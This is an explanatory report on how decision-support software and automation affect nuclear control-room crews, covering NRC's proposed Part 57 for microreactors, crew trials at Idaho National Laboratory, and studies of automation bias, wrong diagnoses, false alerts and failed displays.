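On May 1, 2026, the NRC published a proposal for another licensing route, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. To qualify, a company would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) of radiation. The reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of thorium, uranium and plutonium (National Law Review, *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*).

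The Federal Register (2026) notice distinguishes remote monitoring (observing a plant's data from outside the site) from remote operation (commanding the reactor from outside the site). Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that the proposal could allow both remote and autonomous operation, with one licensed operator overseeing a whole fleet. In the blog post *Part 57*, Devanney reads the draft as allowing a site with no staff if the NRC approves.

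This is possible because many of the designs use gravity and natural convection to remove heat, and need little or no action from operators when something goes wrong. The NRC would look for designs that can prevent or limit accidents without active systems or operator intervention. Part 57 would therefore rest on the premise that the public would be safe even if both the software and the operator did nothing, rather than on confidence in automatic diagnosis.

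Some plants might qualify for Part 57 and still need people to act. The draft in the Federal Register has separate provisions for licensing operators at "operator-dependent facilities", so the company would have to show more than its reactor's small size.

An operator who oversees a fleet, unlike one in a single control room, may also have to handle upsets at several reactors at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person watches 20 reactors, each reactor has an upset every 100 days on average, and each upset needs an hour of attention. The fleet would have an upset about every five days. If the upsets were unrelated, the chance of a second one starting within the same hour would be about 0.8 percent. But identical reactors share design flaws and software, and several might lose their connection in the same storm. The operator would then have less time for each upset.

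Not everyone accepts that these reactors can operate safely on their own. In June 2026, the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected that many of the designs were "largely untested and experimental". Their filing, *Comments of Attorneys General of New Mexico, California, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts* (2026), argues that the NRC should set explicit technical requirements for each type of reactor and fuel instead of letting applicants choose so many of their own standards. The Breakthrough Institute is more sympathetic to lighter rules for low-consequence reactors, but its *Part 57* also lists the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation among the points that will determine whether the proposal works. The NRC itself asked for public comments on this subject.

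Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule, completed that month, as the first major reactor rule finalized under a 2025 executive order on NRC reform. That rule lets companies use results from federal demonstration reactors in their applications for commercial licenses. The order also calls for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, so the older staffing rules could change too. The NRC has proposed what it describes as its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades.

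Demonstration reactors could eventually provide the evidence that the attorneys general find lacking. In August 2026, the US Army's Janus program awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies that will build and operate microreactors at military installations. The contracts show funding and interest, but the useful evidence will come later, from reactors that lose a pump or a communications link and reach a safe state without human help. Months of smooth running would be much weaker evidence about whether anyone needs to be there.

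### When is automation worth it?

The choice can be written as a comparison between two kinds of mistake. Advice fails when the software is right and the crew does not act in time. Automation fails when the software is wrong and the crew, if asked, would not have gone along with it. Ignoring the cost of staff, automation is better when:

p × m × L > (1 − p) × c × H

Here p is the share of the software's recommendations that are right, m is the share of right recommendations that the crew would not carry out in time, and L is the loss from each one missed. c is the share of wrong recommendations that the crew would not carry out, either because it rejects them or because it never gets to them, and H is the harm done by each wrong action.

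Dividing H by L gives a break-even ratio. Advice is the better choice when the harm from a wrong action, divided by the harm from a missed one, exceeds that ratio. The table gives the break-even ratio for three invented situations. In each, 95 percent of the software's recommendations are right, and the crew accepts all the right ones it has time to consider.

| Situation | Recommendations the crew has time to consider | Wrong ones it catches among these | Break-even point (H ÷ L) |
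|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak, with plenty of time | 99% | 90% | 0.2 |
| Busy crew, with some time | 90% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Fast upset, with hardly any time | 40% | 20% | 17 |

When there is plenty of time, automation is worthwhile only if a wrong action does less than about a fifth as much harm as a missed one. The crew loses almost nothing by taking a few minutes to check the advice. For example, PRO-AID detected the 2017 simulator leak well before the plant's alarms did. Earlier diagnosis makes automation technically easier, but it also gives the crew more time, which weakens the reason for automating.

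In the fast upset, automation is the better choice even if a wrong action is 17 times as bad as a missed one. The operator's approval adds little because the operator has no time to form an opinion. The 2012 Idaho report is about this situation.

Better software also changes the result. If engineers could show that 99.9 percent of the recommendations were right, the break-even point for the slow leak would rise from 0.2 to about 11. That is a strong argument for automation in principle, but engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a wrong recommendation to support the 99.9 percent figure.

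A safe fallback mostly strengthens the case for advice, because it usually limits the potential loss to the cost of a shutdown. Without one, the loss could be a damaged reactor, and waiting for the operator's approval would be much harder to justify.

The same comparison explains why plants automate the trip itself. A wrong trip loses some production, while a missed one could mean losing the reactor, so H is tiny compared with L and designers can accept quite a few unnecessary trips. For a microreactor that stays safe whatever anyone does, both H and L may be small, and the decision to automate could then depend on the crew's wages, which the formula leaves out.

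The answer can therefore differ between two faults in the same plant. Isolating the leaking demineralizer reroutes the coolant based on a diagnosis, and if the leak is somewhere else, the crew has lost time it needed to find it. If the leak is slow, it makes sense to ask a person first. Starting charging pump B when pump A stops is simpler, easy to reverse and usually harmless, so it is a better candidate for automation. The main danger is that pump A stopped for lack of water at its inlet, in which case pump B would run dry too. Either a controller or an operator would need to check the inlet pressure before starting pump B.

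## Does the advice improve what crews do?

Whether advice works better than automation depends on how often crews act on good recommendations in time and how often they reject bad ones. Idaho National Laboratory tried its prototype on three licensed crews in 2016 and 2017, but the researchers mainly sought the operators' opinions and did not count either. Most of the figures on speed and errors come from experiments with students, who did simpler tasks.

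### Two crews and three control boards

In the second phase of the project, the researchers demonstrated the prototype to a group of operators. According to *Computerized Operator Support System*, the operators thought it would be an effective aid and suggested more features.

In August 2016, two crews of three licensed operators came to the laboratory in consecutive weeks. They dealt with a fault themselves on three versions of the board for the chemical and volume control system. One version copied the board in their own plant, another added digital displays of a kind utilities could already buy, and the third had both those displays and the support system.

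In each case, a faulty temperature controller stopped the letdown flow. On the conventional board, the controller's target value rose over 100 seconds. Cooling water flow increased briefly, then fell to its minimum of 20 percent, and the letdown water became hotter. An automatic interlock closed one valve at 135°F (57°C) and another at 138°F (59°C). In the version with the support system, the controller failed high, jumped around for a few seconds and then failed low, with the same consequences.

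The comparison was imperfect because the faults began slightly differently and a crew that had already lost letdown once would recognize it more quickly the next time. Timing the crews would therefore have measured practice as well as the effect of the support system.

Ulrich and colleagues thought performance figures from so few people would have limited validity, so they used discussions instead. An independent consultant with more than 30 years of experience led one after each scenario, asking the same questions about each board, and the researchers looked for themes in their notes. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* describes the two-crew assessment as an evaluation of "crew performance", but the evidence it gives is the operators' feedback.

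Both crews considered live readings and trends inside the procedure steps a significant improvement. They also asked for help with diagnosis, so that they could act on a developing problem earlier. They wanted to look ahead in the procedure and to have the current step stand out more.

The crews strongly disliked the gray screens and preferred the traditional red and green valve indicators. They had worked with red and green for years, so their reaction doesn't show whether the gray design is worse or just unfamiliar. They welcomed some trend graphs because these help operators predict what will happen next, but warned of "death by information" if there were too many.

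Some requests were simple. For example, the operators wanted the screen to list the charging pumps in the same order as the training materials, such as C, B and A from top to bottom.

### A third crew with a live diagnosis

A third crew from the same plant visited in August 2017 and dealt with the letdown leak and the failed pump seal while PRO-AID ran live. The crew found the early warning of the leak useful and quickly confirmed the seal failure.

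The results are promising, but the crew did not face the same faults without the support system, so they do not show how much sooner a crew would act with it. PRO-AID was almost 26 minutes ahead of the plant's alarms on the leak. Operators on a conventional board might also have noticed the reduced letdown flow before the alarm, particularly since this crew named it as the key reading, so the time saved could be much less.

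The same crew tried the simpler support system for the turbine, thinking aloud as they worked. Their comments were largely positive, including several that such a system could relieve some of the burden of operating the plant. They preferred a trend graph of the problem to a text message. They also wanted the system to have a permanent place on the screen, so they could see it even when it had found no faults.

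The operators asked for a delay between fault messages to prevent a flood of them. Ulrich and colleagues considered this unnecessary because software that identifies the root cause can filter out the alarms that follow from it. That is true if the software identifies the right cause. The operators also wanted a scrollable list of past faults, which would help them judge whether a new one was genuine.

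### When the display takes all the attention

In cognitive tunneling, also called the keyhole effect, a person concentrates so hard on one source of information that they miss others that matter. A support system could cause this even when it works as intended, because it is supposed to direct attention to one part of the plant.

Operators raised this concern in both studies. In 2016, the researchers improvised a variation that put the computer-based procedure at the reactor operators' control boards instead of the supervisor's workstation. This trial suggested that the operators might respond more quickly, but they said they were inclined to focus on the procedure and overlook other information. One suggestion was to let the supervisor follow their progress from the workstation while monitoring the whole plant.

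The 2017 crew had a similar worry about the turbine display. A correct diagnosis would draw their attention to the faulty component, but a wrong one could draw it away from the real cause.

Ulrich and colleagues answer that operators can quickly dismiss a warning. The turbine display also highlights the suspect component among related equipment, so operators can judge the warning in context. This may help, but an operator who has already accepted the diagnosis has little reason to check the neighboring readings. The studies did not measure whether tunneling occurred, so it remains a plausible concern raised by experienced operators. Deliberately giving crews wrong advice would be a better test.

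### How much can three crews show?

The sample is three crews rather than nine independent operators, because the members of a crew work on the same fault and hear one another's opinions. If the support system made no difference, so that each crew was equally likely to do better with or without it, two crews would both do better with it 25 percent of the time. Five crews would all do better with it only about 3 percent of the time, so that result would be much harder to dismiss as luck.

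Small studies are more useful for finding common problems. If a feature bothers half of all crews, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of three crews will have trouble with it. The chance is only 14 percent for a problem that affects one crew in 20. Three crews were therefore enough to discover that operators disliked gray screens, but not to rule out a rare and dangerous misunderstanding.

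The three crews also came from one plant, and those in the 2016 study had little experience of modern digital controls. The evidence supports Ulrich and colleagues' statement that the project "demonstrated promise", but not their statement elsewhere that it demonstrated the system's "effectiveness".

### Choosing the right procedure

Experiments on the narrower task of diagnosing faults have produced firmer results. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* (Chuang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2012) compared operators' original way of diagnosing faults with one that included an expert system, which quickly suggested abnormal operating procedures that were likely to apply. The expert system made diagnosis easier and reduced errors.

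*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a similar experiment with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear operators. They trained, passed a qualification test and then used software to identify the right abnormal operating procedure. With its help, they made 25 percent fewer errors, took 25 percent less time and were 18 percent more accurate. They also reported less mental workload and preferred having the software.

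These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If every decision was either accurate or an error, and both figures are relative changes, accuracy must have risen from about 58 to 69 percent. That would be a useful gain, but the students would still have been wrong almost a third of the time. Licensed operators have much more practice at matching symptoms to procedures, so they might start out more accurate and gain less.

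Abbas and colleagues also mention a rule-based system for the first stage of a nuclear emergency. In scenario tests, it reduced the number of tasks by 95 percent, but its developers acknowledged that they still needed to verify its effectiveness rigorously. A crew with fewer tasks could still make the wrong decision in one of those that remain.

### An estimate from probabilities

In *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, Lee, Kim and Seong (2008) of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology calculated the benefit of support without testing any operators. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities in which evidence about one item changes the probabilities of the others.

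Their imaginary operator considers four possible plant states: normal operation, a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube and a broken steam line. The operator looks at 15 indicators, each of which is rising, falling or steady, and updates the probability of each state using Bayes' rule:

P(state | reading) = P(reading | state) × P(state) ÷ P(reading)

The network allows for sensor failures, so an unexpected reading does not automatically rule out a state. Lee and colleagues then added the chance of error at four steps, all of which the operator must get right to succeed: reading the indicators, assessing the situation, choosing an operation and carrying it out.

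In the test scenario, a steam generator tube ruptures while all the pressurizer's pressure sensors have failed from a common cause. The automatic systems therefore do not trip the reactor or start safety injection. The first task is to trip the reactor by hand, and the second is to isolate the damaged steam generator.

Support changes the probabilities in different ways. Digital indicators are easier to read than analog ones, and a computerized procedure with check-off boxes makes it less likely that the operator will skip a step. Another program warns about inappropriate actions. The effect of the fault-diagnosis system depends on how the operator responds to it:

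P(correct assessment) = b × [f + (1 − f) × q] + (1 − b) × f × r

Here b is the chance that the operator would be right without help, and f is the chance that the software is right. q is the chance that an operator who was right keeps the correct view when the software is wrong. r is the chance that an operator who was wrong accepts the correction when the software is right. Lee and colleagues set both q and r at 50 percent for skilled operators and 30 percent for novices.

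Suppose a skilled operator would correctly assess 9,900 of 10,000 events without help. With software that is right 95 percent of the time, the operator would abandon about 248 correct assessments and fix about 48 wrong ones, leaving 9,700 correct. With software that is right 99.9 percent of the time, the operator would assess 9,945 correctly.

When q and r are both 50 percent, the diagnosis helps only if the software is right more often than the operator. Novices need software with a larger advantage over them, because under these assumptions they give up correct views more often and accept corrections less often. The full network includes other steps, so its results do not follow this rule exactly.

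The table gives the calculated chance that a skilled operator fails to trip the reactor.

| Support | Diagnosis right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time | Right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74% | 1.74% | 1.74% |
| Fault diagnosis only | 2.92% | 1.66% | 1.40% |
| Computerized procedure only | 1.39% | 1.39% | 1.39% |
| Digital indicators, diagnosis and procedure | 1.95% | 0.95% | 0.50% |

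The combined system cuts the chance of failure by 71 percent with the most reliable diagnosis, but raises it by about 12 percent with the least reliable. In that case, a computerized procedure alone would be the better choice, since its benefit does not depend on a diagnosis.

The results for isolating the steam generator were similar, except that a skilled operator still did slightly better with all the support systems than with none when the systems were 95 percent reliable. In absolute terms, novices gained more than skilled operators from the most reliable version of the systems.

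The 71 percent figure follows from the model's inputs. Most of the human error rates came from a 1983 handbook, and Lee and colleagues assumed the software's reliability and the chances that operators would accept or reject its advice. No operators took part, so the study could not test these assumptions. The model also represents one person instead of a crew, and it treats the diagnosis as equally reliable when the pressure sensors have failed, even though that is when software might go wrong.

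Lee and colleagues describe the model as a feasibility study and call for experiments. The model is still useful for deciding what to measure. Experiments that record only how often the software is right would miss q and r, which determine whether a good diagnosis helps and how much damage a bad one does.

### A simulated chemical plant

Abbas and colleagues carried out a larger experiment on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Most participants were chemical engineering students. Two groups had the same on-screen procedures, but one also had a box with advice from an AI system. Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants in total, but their group sizes, 23 without the advice and 25 with it, add up to 48.

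The software used a probabilistic model of the plant to find the likely cause of a problem and select the relevant steps of the procedure. A second program, trained by trial and error, suggested exact control settings. The box displayed a setting only if it fell within the range the plant model identified as appropriate. Participants still had to make the adjustments themselves.

Each participant worked through three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic control of a methanol tank's pressure failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant had to reduce the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure. The third began with a temperature-control failure that nobody could fix from the control room. While a field operator dealt with it, the participant had to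 keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

The group with advice reacted faster, cleared the critical alarm sooner and had fewer alarms. Its control actions were closer to those in the operating manual, and it reported a lower workload. But the two groups recovered the plant nearly equally well, and the consequences of the upsets were nearly the same. In the third scenario, people with advice found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow the suggested settings precisely.

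Abbas and colleagues report better overall performance without the advice. This is confusing because they graded overall performance by recovery time, and the group with advice recovered faster. Perhaps higher scores on their scale meant worse performance.

The paper's claims about situation awareness also conflict. The abstract reports an increase, but the group with advice scored lower than the group without it. Within the group with advice, awareness scores were higher among people who acknowledged the advice more often. This might explain the claim in the abstract, but it does not show that receiving advice raised anyone's awareness.

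Eye-tracking data from 17 participants showed that, during critical alarms, those with advice looked more at the suggestions than at the full procedure. The group with advice also opened fewer plant diagrams. This could be an early sign of tunneling, or just an efficient way to work when the advice is good. The experiment could not show which, because the researchers treated the software's suggested settings as optimal.

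Nuclear crews work under different conditions from a student working alone. They are licensed, they train together, and a supervisor can watch the whole plant while someone else follows a procedure. They also have emergency procedures to follow and an automatic protection system as backup. A crew might therefore gain less speed from advice than a student would, but it might also be better at noticing what the advice leaves out.

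### Recent trials

Some of the newest work tests the software without a crew. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (2025) describes two experiments on an AI agent, a program that can use documents and other software to complete a task. In one, the agent dealt with an abnormal boron concentration, and in the other, it had to write a new procedure modeled on an existing manual. The agent could execute commands and adjust operating parameters, but neither experiment measured whether it helped an operator.

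*Extended Testing Strategies for Enhancing Reliability of an Intelligent Decision Support System* (Jang and Koo, 2026) addresses how to test a prototype for nuclear plants. Reliable software is necessary for good advice, but crews could still ignore that advice or follow it too late.

### Which of the six steps improve?

| Study | Design | Outcome | Strength as evidence about nuclear crews |
|---|---|---|---|
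| Ulrich and colleagues, 2016 | Two licensed crews, three versions of the board | Liked live readings and trends, disliked gray screens | Useful for design, weak on performance |
| Ulrich and colleagues, 2017 | One licensed crew, no comparison without support | Confirmed a seal failure before any alarm | Shows that it can work, not how often |
| Chuang and colleagues | Diagnosis with and without an expert system | Easier diagnosis and fewer errors | Relevant task, but the size of the gain is unclear |
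| Procedure experiment summarized by Abbas and colleagues | 32 graduate students | 25% fewer errors and 25% less time | Moderate for choosing procedures, but no licensed crews |
| Lee and colleagues | Probability model, no participants | From 71% fewer failures to trip the reactor to 12% more | None as an observed benefit |
| Chemical plant experiment by Abbas and colleagues | Two groups, with and without advice | Faster action, similar final outcomes, lower awareness scores | Moderate for speed, but indirect |
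| *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* | Two tests of the software | Executed commands and adjusted parameters | None about crews |

Of the six steps, diagnosis has the strongest evidence of benefit. Students chose procedures faster and more accurately with help, and a licensed crew used the warning about the pump seal to confirm the fault. Detection also looks promising because the crew learned of that fault without an alarm, but nobody tested how soon the crew would have noticed the leak unaided.

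Most of the evidence on mitigation comes from the chemical plant, where people acted sooner and chose more accurate settings but ended up with similar results. Speed may matter more in a nuclear plant if acting sooner lets the crew isolate a leak instead of having to trip the reactor. The Idaho studies were not designed to measure how often that would happen.

There is little evidence on whether validating readings helps operators. The turbine display replaced bad readings with estimates, but the researchers did not test whether this improved operators' decisions. Operators liked the trend graphs, but advice could make monitoring worse. The lower awareness scores in the chemical plant suggest that people with advice may keep less track of everything else.

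Recovery, the last step, is untested. The Idaho researchers stopped the pump-seal scenario after the diagnosis. In the chemical plant experiment, "recovery" meant clearing an alarm, which is only the start of returning a nuclear plant to its earlier condition.

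## What happens when the advice is wrong or the system fails?

In the Idaho trials, the advice was at worst vague. A support system in regular use would eventually give wrong advice or stop working, and the crew would have to notice the problem before they could respond. The table separates six kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the crew would see | What the crew can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
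| Missed fault | No message, while a reading slowly drifts | Trend graphs, ordinary alarms and, in the end, the plant protection system |
| False alert | A warning that no other reading supports | Related instruments, or a colleague sent to look at the equipment |
| Confident wrong diagnosis | A high percentage, a highlighted component and a procedure to match | Readings that the diagnosis did not use, and procedures that start from symptoms |
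| Right diagnosis, wrong procedure | Steps that do not have the expected effect | The procedure's instructions for that case, the supervisor or another procedure |
| Stale data | Plausible readings that stay put when an operator moves a valve | Gauges with their own wiring, and readings taken out in the plant |
| Frozen system | A screen that neither changes nor responds | The control boards and paper procedures |

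A confident wrong diagnosis is especially hard to notice because the percentage, the highlighting and the procedure all come from the same mistake and so agree with one another. A missed fault can be nearly as hard to notice, because the plant's automatic controls may hide it. If a small leak lowers the level in a tank, a control valve may let in more water and hold the level steady until the valve is fully open. The recommender's strip stays blank throughout, as it does when nothing is wrong.

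### Less practice, harder problems

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, then ask people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operators get less practice but must still handle the unusual cases, which need the most skill. Bainbridge added that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens.

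The Idaho design avoids part of this problem because operators still work the controls. But diagnosing faults is also a skill, and a crew that mostly confirms the system's diagnoses gets less practice at it.

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. The two overlap, and researchers distinguish them in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They examined both at the first failure after repeated good advice, when people have little reason to be suspicious.

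### Nuclear crews with misleading instruments

The most relevant nuclear experiments gave crews wrong readings rather than wrong advice. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025 as NUREG/CR-7264, describes one from the Halden Reactor Project. Two crews each worked through five simulated accidents, one with normal instruments and four with some indications missing or wrong.

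The crews noticed the bad indications in most of these accidents. Typically, someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who checked it against other instruments. Sometimes a reading stayed the same after an operator did something that should have changed it, such as opening a valve. When the crews missed a bad indication, they were concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure. This resembles the tunneling that worried the Idaho operators.

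Although the crews noticed the problem, they were confused at first and took longer to manage the accident. Instrument failures also led them to use incorrect procedures. With only two crews, the researchers could not reliably quantify these effects.

The operators trusted the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. That is a reason to be careful with the Idaho turbine display, which can replace a bad reading with an estimate. An accurate estimate is more useful than a missing reading, but a wrong estimate is harder for an operator to notice.

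In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) examined what would happen if an attacker made a failing plant look normal. They put two licensed operators in the Idaho simulator and staged two kinds of coolant loss. In one, valves opened and let high-pressure coolant into a system not built for that pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The indicators were accurate in some runs and falsely showed normal conditions in others.

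The core had enough cooling in every run. The operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false indications. The operators noticed that some indicators did not match their control actions, and in one discussion they joked that the cause could be a cyberattack.

The result is reassuring but weak. It comes from one crew of two, whereas a real crew would have about five. The runs with true indications came first, while the operators were still struggling to find the right panels, which probably made those runs seem harder. The plant's safety systems also took some actions automatically, so the operators did not keep the core cool on their own.

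The operators spent the first day trying to diagnose the faults, then went back to what they considered normal practice, which was to follow the procedures and leave diagnosis until the plant was stable. Procedures that start from symptoms therefore give a crew some protection against a wrong diagnosis, but less against losing production, because avoiding a trip often depends on finding the cause in time.

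### When the diagnosis itself is wrong

In the best-documented experiment on wrong advice, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor failed, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen and pressure within limits while they waited for it.

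One group of 14 students worked without help, and three other groups of 14 had diagnostic software. One group's version gave only a diagnosis, the second group's also recommended actions, and the third group's carried out the actions once the student approved. The researchers told the students that the software was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The software then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the next one wrong.

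Of the 42 students with software, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis: 6 with the first version, 7 with the second and 5 with the third. Without software, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore not especially difficult in itself, and the wrong advice made it harder to diagnose.

Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the software was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the advice was correct, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in. A control-room log showing that an operator opened the right screens would therefore be poor evidence that the operator had checked the diagnosis.

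Even so, the software helped on average. Students who had it made almost no mistakes when it was right, and they diagnosed roughly 98 percent of all 19 faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent in the group without it. If people always behaved as these students did, the software would improve accuracy as long as it was right more than about 79 percent of the time.

Licensed operators may be much better at diagnosis than the students were. If they were right 99 percent of the time without help, and wrong advice misled them as often as it misled the students, the software would have to be right about 98 percent of the time to improve their accuracy. Average accuracy leaves out the severity of mistakes, and one bad diagnosis could do more harm than many good ones prevent.

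Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. Manzey and colleagues summarize an earlier study in which pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail, which require different responses. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but with wrong advice they made worse decisions than with none, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something did not fit. The effect was stronger when the software recommended a response as well as identifying the ice.

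That study supports the more limited advice of the Idaho turbine display, which does not recommend a procedure. The life-support experiment does not support this limit, because students who received only a diagnosis accepted a wrong one about as often as the other students did.

### Helping people to check

One remedy researchers have tested is letting people experience a failure during training. In earlier simulation experiments, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the software fail generally checked it less. Manzey and colleagues followed up with 88 more students in the same kind of simulation and found that a failure changed people's behavior more than a run of good advice did. A simulator instructor could include some wrong diagnoses among the correct ones, though too many would teach crews to ignore the system.

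Another remedy is to display the evidence for a diagnosis. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three full-scope simulator studies of this general idea with licensed nuclear crews. The first two showed crews the workings of local automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks, and the third did the same for software that carried out procedures. None of this automation gave diagnostic advice, so the studies are only indirect evidence about how a crew would treat a cause proposed by the system.

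The 11 students looked at the evidence without noticing it, which suggests that displaying it may not be enough. A screen could instead show the operator a question that the evidence answers, such as whether the sump level is rising. It could also hold back the diagnosis until the operator has recorded a first opinion. The operator would then have to read the instruments before seeing the software's diagnosis, and any disagreement would be clear to the whole crew.

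None of the experiments described here tested this. There would be time for it during a slow leak that the software detects 26 minutes before the first alarm, but it would make less sense after a charging pump stops, when the crew may have only a few minutes to spare.

An independent instrument can also expose a wrong diagnosis, as the sump level does for a leaking pipe. The NRC report explains why the instrument has to be independent with the example of a tank that has a level sensor and an outlet flow meter, but no inlet meter. The software calculates the inflow from the outflow and the change in level. If the level sensor drifts upward, the calculated inflow rises with it. The screen then shows a consistent but false picture, with more water entering than leaving and the level rising. With a meter at the inlet, the operator would see that the flows in and out were equal, so the level could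 not be rising.

In one experiment, 44 students ran a simulated pasteurizer. Half had a full set of sensors, and half had a minimal set, so some values had to be calculated. Some students in each half used a conventional diagram, and the others used a graphical display that showed how the readings were related. Students using the graphical display made the best diagnoses of the four groups when they had full sensors and the worst when they had minimal sensors. In three of the four groups, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct.

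The values that PRO-AID calculates have the same weakness, since they cannot be used to check the sensors they are calculated from. A calculated value misled an operator at St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida in June 2006. A software error made the calculated feedwater flow slightly too low, which made the reactor's indicated power too low, and the operator raised the actual power above the licensed limit.

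### Why most alerts could be false

Even a very good monitor can produce mostly false alerts if real faults are rare. In an invented example, a monitor watches one system for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. A real fault occurs in one of those hours, and the monitor has a 99 percent chance of detecting it. In each of the other 9,999 hours, it has a 0.1 percent chance of raising a false alert.

share of alerts that are genuine = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9,999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

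The crew would receive about ten false alerts for every genuine one. That is less than one a month, so the workload would be small. But after nine or ten wasted checks, an operator may dismiss a genuine alert. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor never missed a fault, only 9 percent of its alerts would be genuine. Cutting the false-alert rate to 0.01 percent would raise that share to about 50 percent.

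A second check can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose it confirms 95 percent of genuine alerts and 5 percent of false ones. The table also includes a case where half the false alerts come from a faulty sensor that both checks use, so the second check always confirms those.

| Arrangement | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.99 | 10.0 | 9% |
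| With an independent second check | 0.94 | 0.5 | 65% |
| With a second check that shares a sensor | 0.94 | 5.2 | 15% |

The independent check makes an alert much more believable, but it rejects some real faults. If the system hid every unconfirmed alert, it would report 94 percent of faults instead of 99 percent. Displaying those alerts less prominently would be safer than hiding them. A shared sensor removes most of the benefit of having two checks, even though the crew would still see them agree.

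A percentage on the screen can mislead operators. The monitor in this example raises no alert in 99.9 percent of healthy hours, but only 9 percent of its alerts indicate a real fault. If a designer put "99.9%" beside each alert, operators would naturally read it as the chance of a real fault. A diagnostic program can produce a similar error if it assumes that one of the faults in its model has occurred. It may then assign a probability of 99.9 percent to the best match when the true cause is a fault outside the model, or when nothing is wrong.

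Checking a system's calibration means comparing its stated confidence with how often its diagnoses are correct. To support a rating of 99.9 percent, engineers would need about 3,000 diagnoses without a mistake. At one real fault per 10,000 hours, a single monitored system would take more than 3,400 years to produce that many faults.

In practice, most of the cases would have to come from simulators or from many plants. The test would also need cases without faults, to measure how often the program reports a fault in a healthy plant. Without such data, it would be more honest for a display to call a leak "likely" and list the readings that support it.

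### When the procedure does not fit

A crew can know what is wrong and still lack usable instructions. On June 29, 2007, a failed diode at North Anna Unit 2 in Virginia produced a false signal to start emergency water injection. According to the NRC report, the operators worked out that the signal was false, but they could reset only one of the two sets of equipment and had no procedure for a signal that would not reset.

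A relief valve opened and closed about 50 times, and 2,800 gallons (about 10,600 liters) of reactor coolant reached the containment basement. The crew had to send people to operate valves by hand. Technicians set up the safety system's logic incorrectly because their troubleshooting sheet was not comprehensive enough, but someone caught the error during the recovery. The plant reached cold shutdown the next morning. Inspectors noted that for several actions, the operators relied on their own knowledge and skill instead of a procedure.

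No support system was involved, but one might not have helped. If the system's table had linked "false injection signal" to the existing procedure, the crew would have been just as stuck despite a correct diagnosis.

A procedure can also fit the diagnosis but not the current state of the plant. For example, starting charging pump B is the wrong response if pump A stopped for lack of water. Before each important action, the crew can guard against this by stating which reading should change and how soon. If it doesn't, they stop and reconsider. The Halden crews caught some bad indications in much the same way.

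Operators may also stick with a procedure for too long. In *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, Andersen et al. (2018) examined whether procedures can bias decisions by re-analyzing a simulator study of five licensed crews whose procedures were not sufficient for the emergency. A recommender could add to any such bias by attaching a diagnosis and a percentage to the procedure it opens.

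### Old readings on a working screen

Operators can mistake a frozen screen for a sign that the plant is calm. The NRC report describes a case in which the computer behind a plant's overhead alarm panel locked up, and the crew did not notice for more than an hour. An operator discovered the failure when a separate printer recorded an alarm but the matching window on the panel stayed dark. The crew had no procedure for losing the panel, and nobody had trained them to check routinely that it was working.

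At a chemical plant, an upset overloaded the control computer, which stopped updating the screens. Operators adjusted valves, and when the readings didn't change, they kept going until the valves were fully open or fully closed. This made the upset worse, and the unit eventually had an emergency shutdown.

The Idaho prototype's green circle would stop pulsing if the program froze, but it could keep pulsing after the link to the plant had failed, while the display still showed old readings. Each group of readings needs its own indication that it is current, such as the time of its last update, and the diagnosis should stop if its data are too old.

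An indicator that shows equipment is working can also be wrong. Before a reactor trip at the Perry plant in Ohio in 2007, a status light showed that a power supply in the digital feedwater controls was normal, but the supply had deteriorated too far to carry the load when a second one failed. A status light should be based on a test of whether the equipment can do its job, not just whether it is on.

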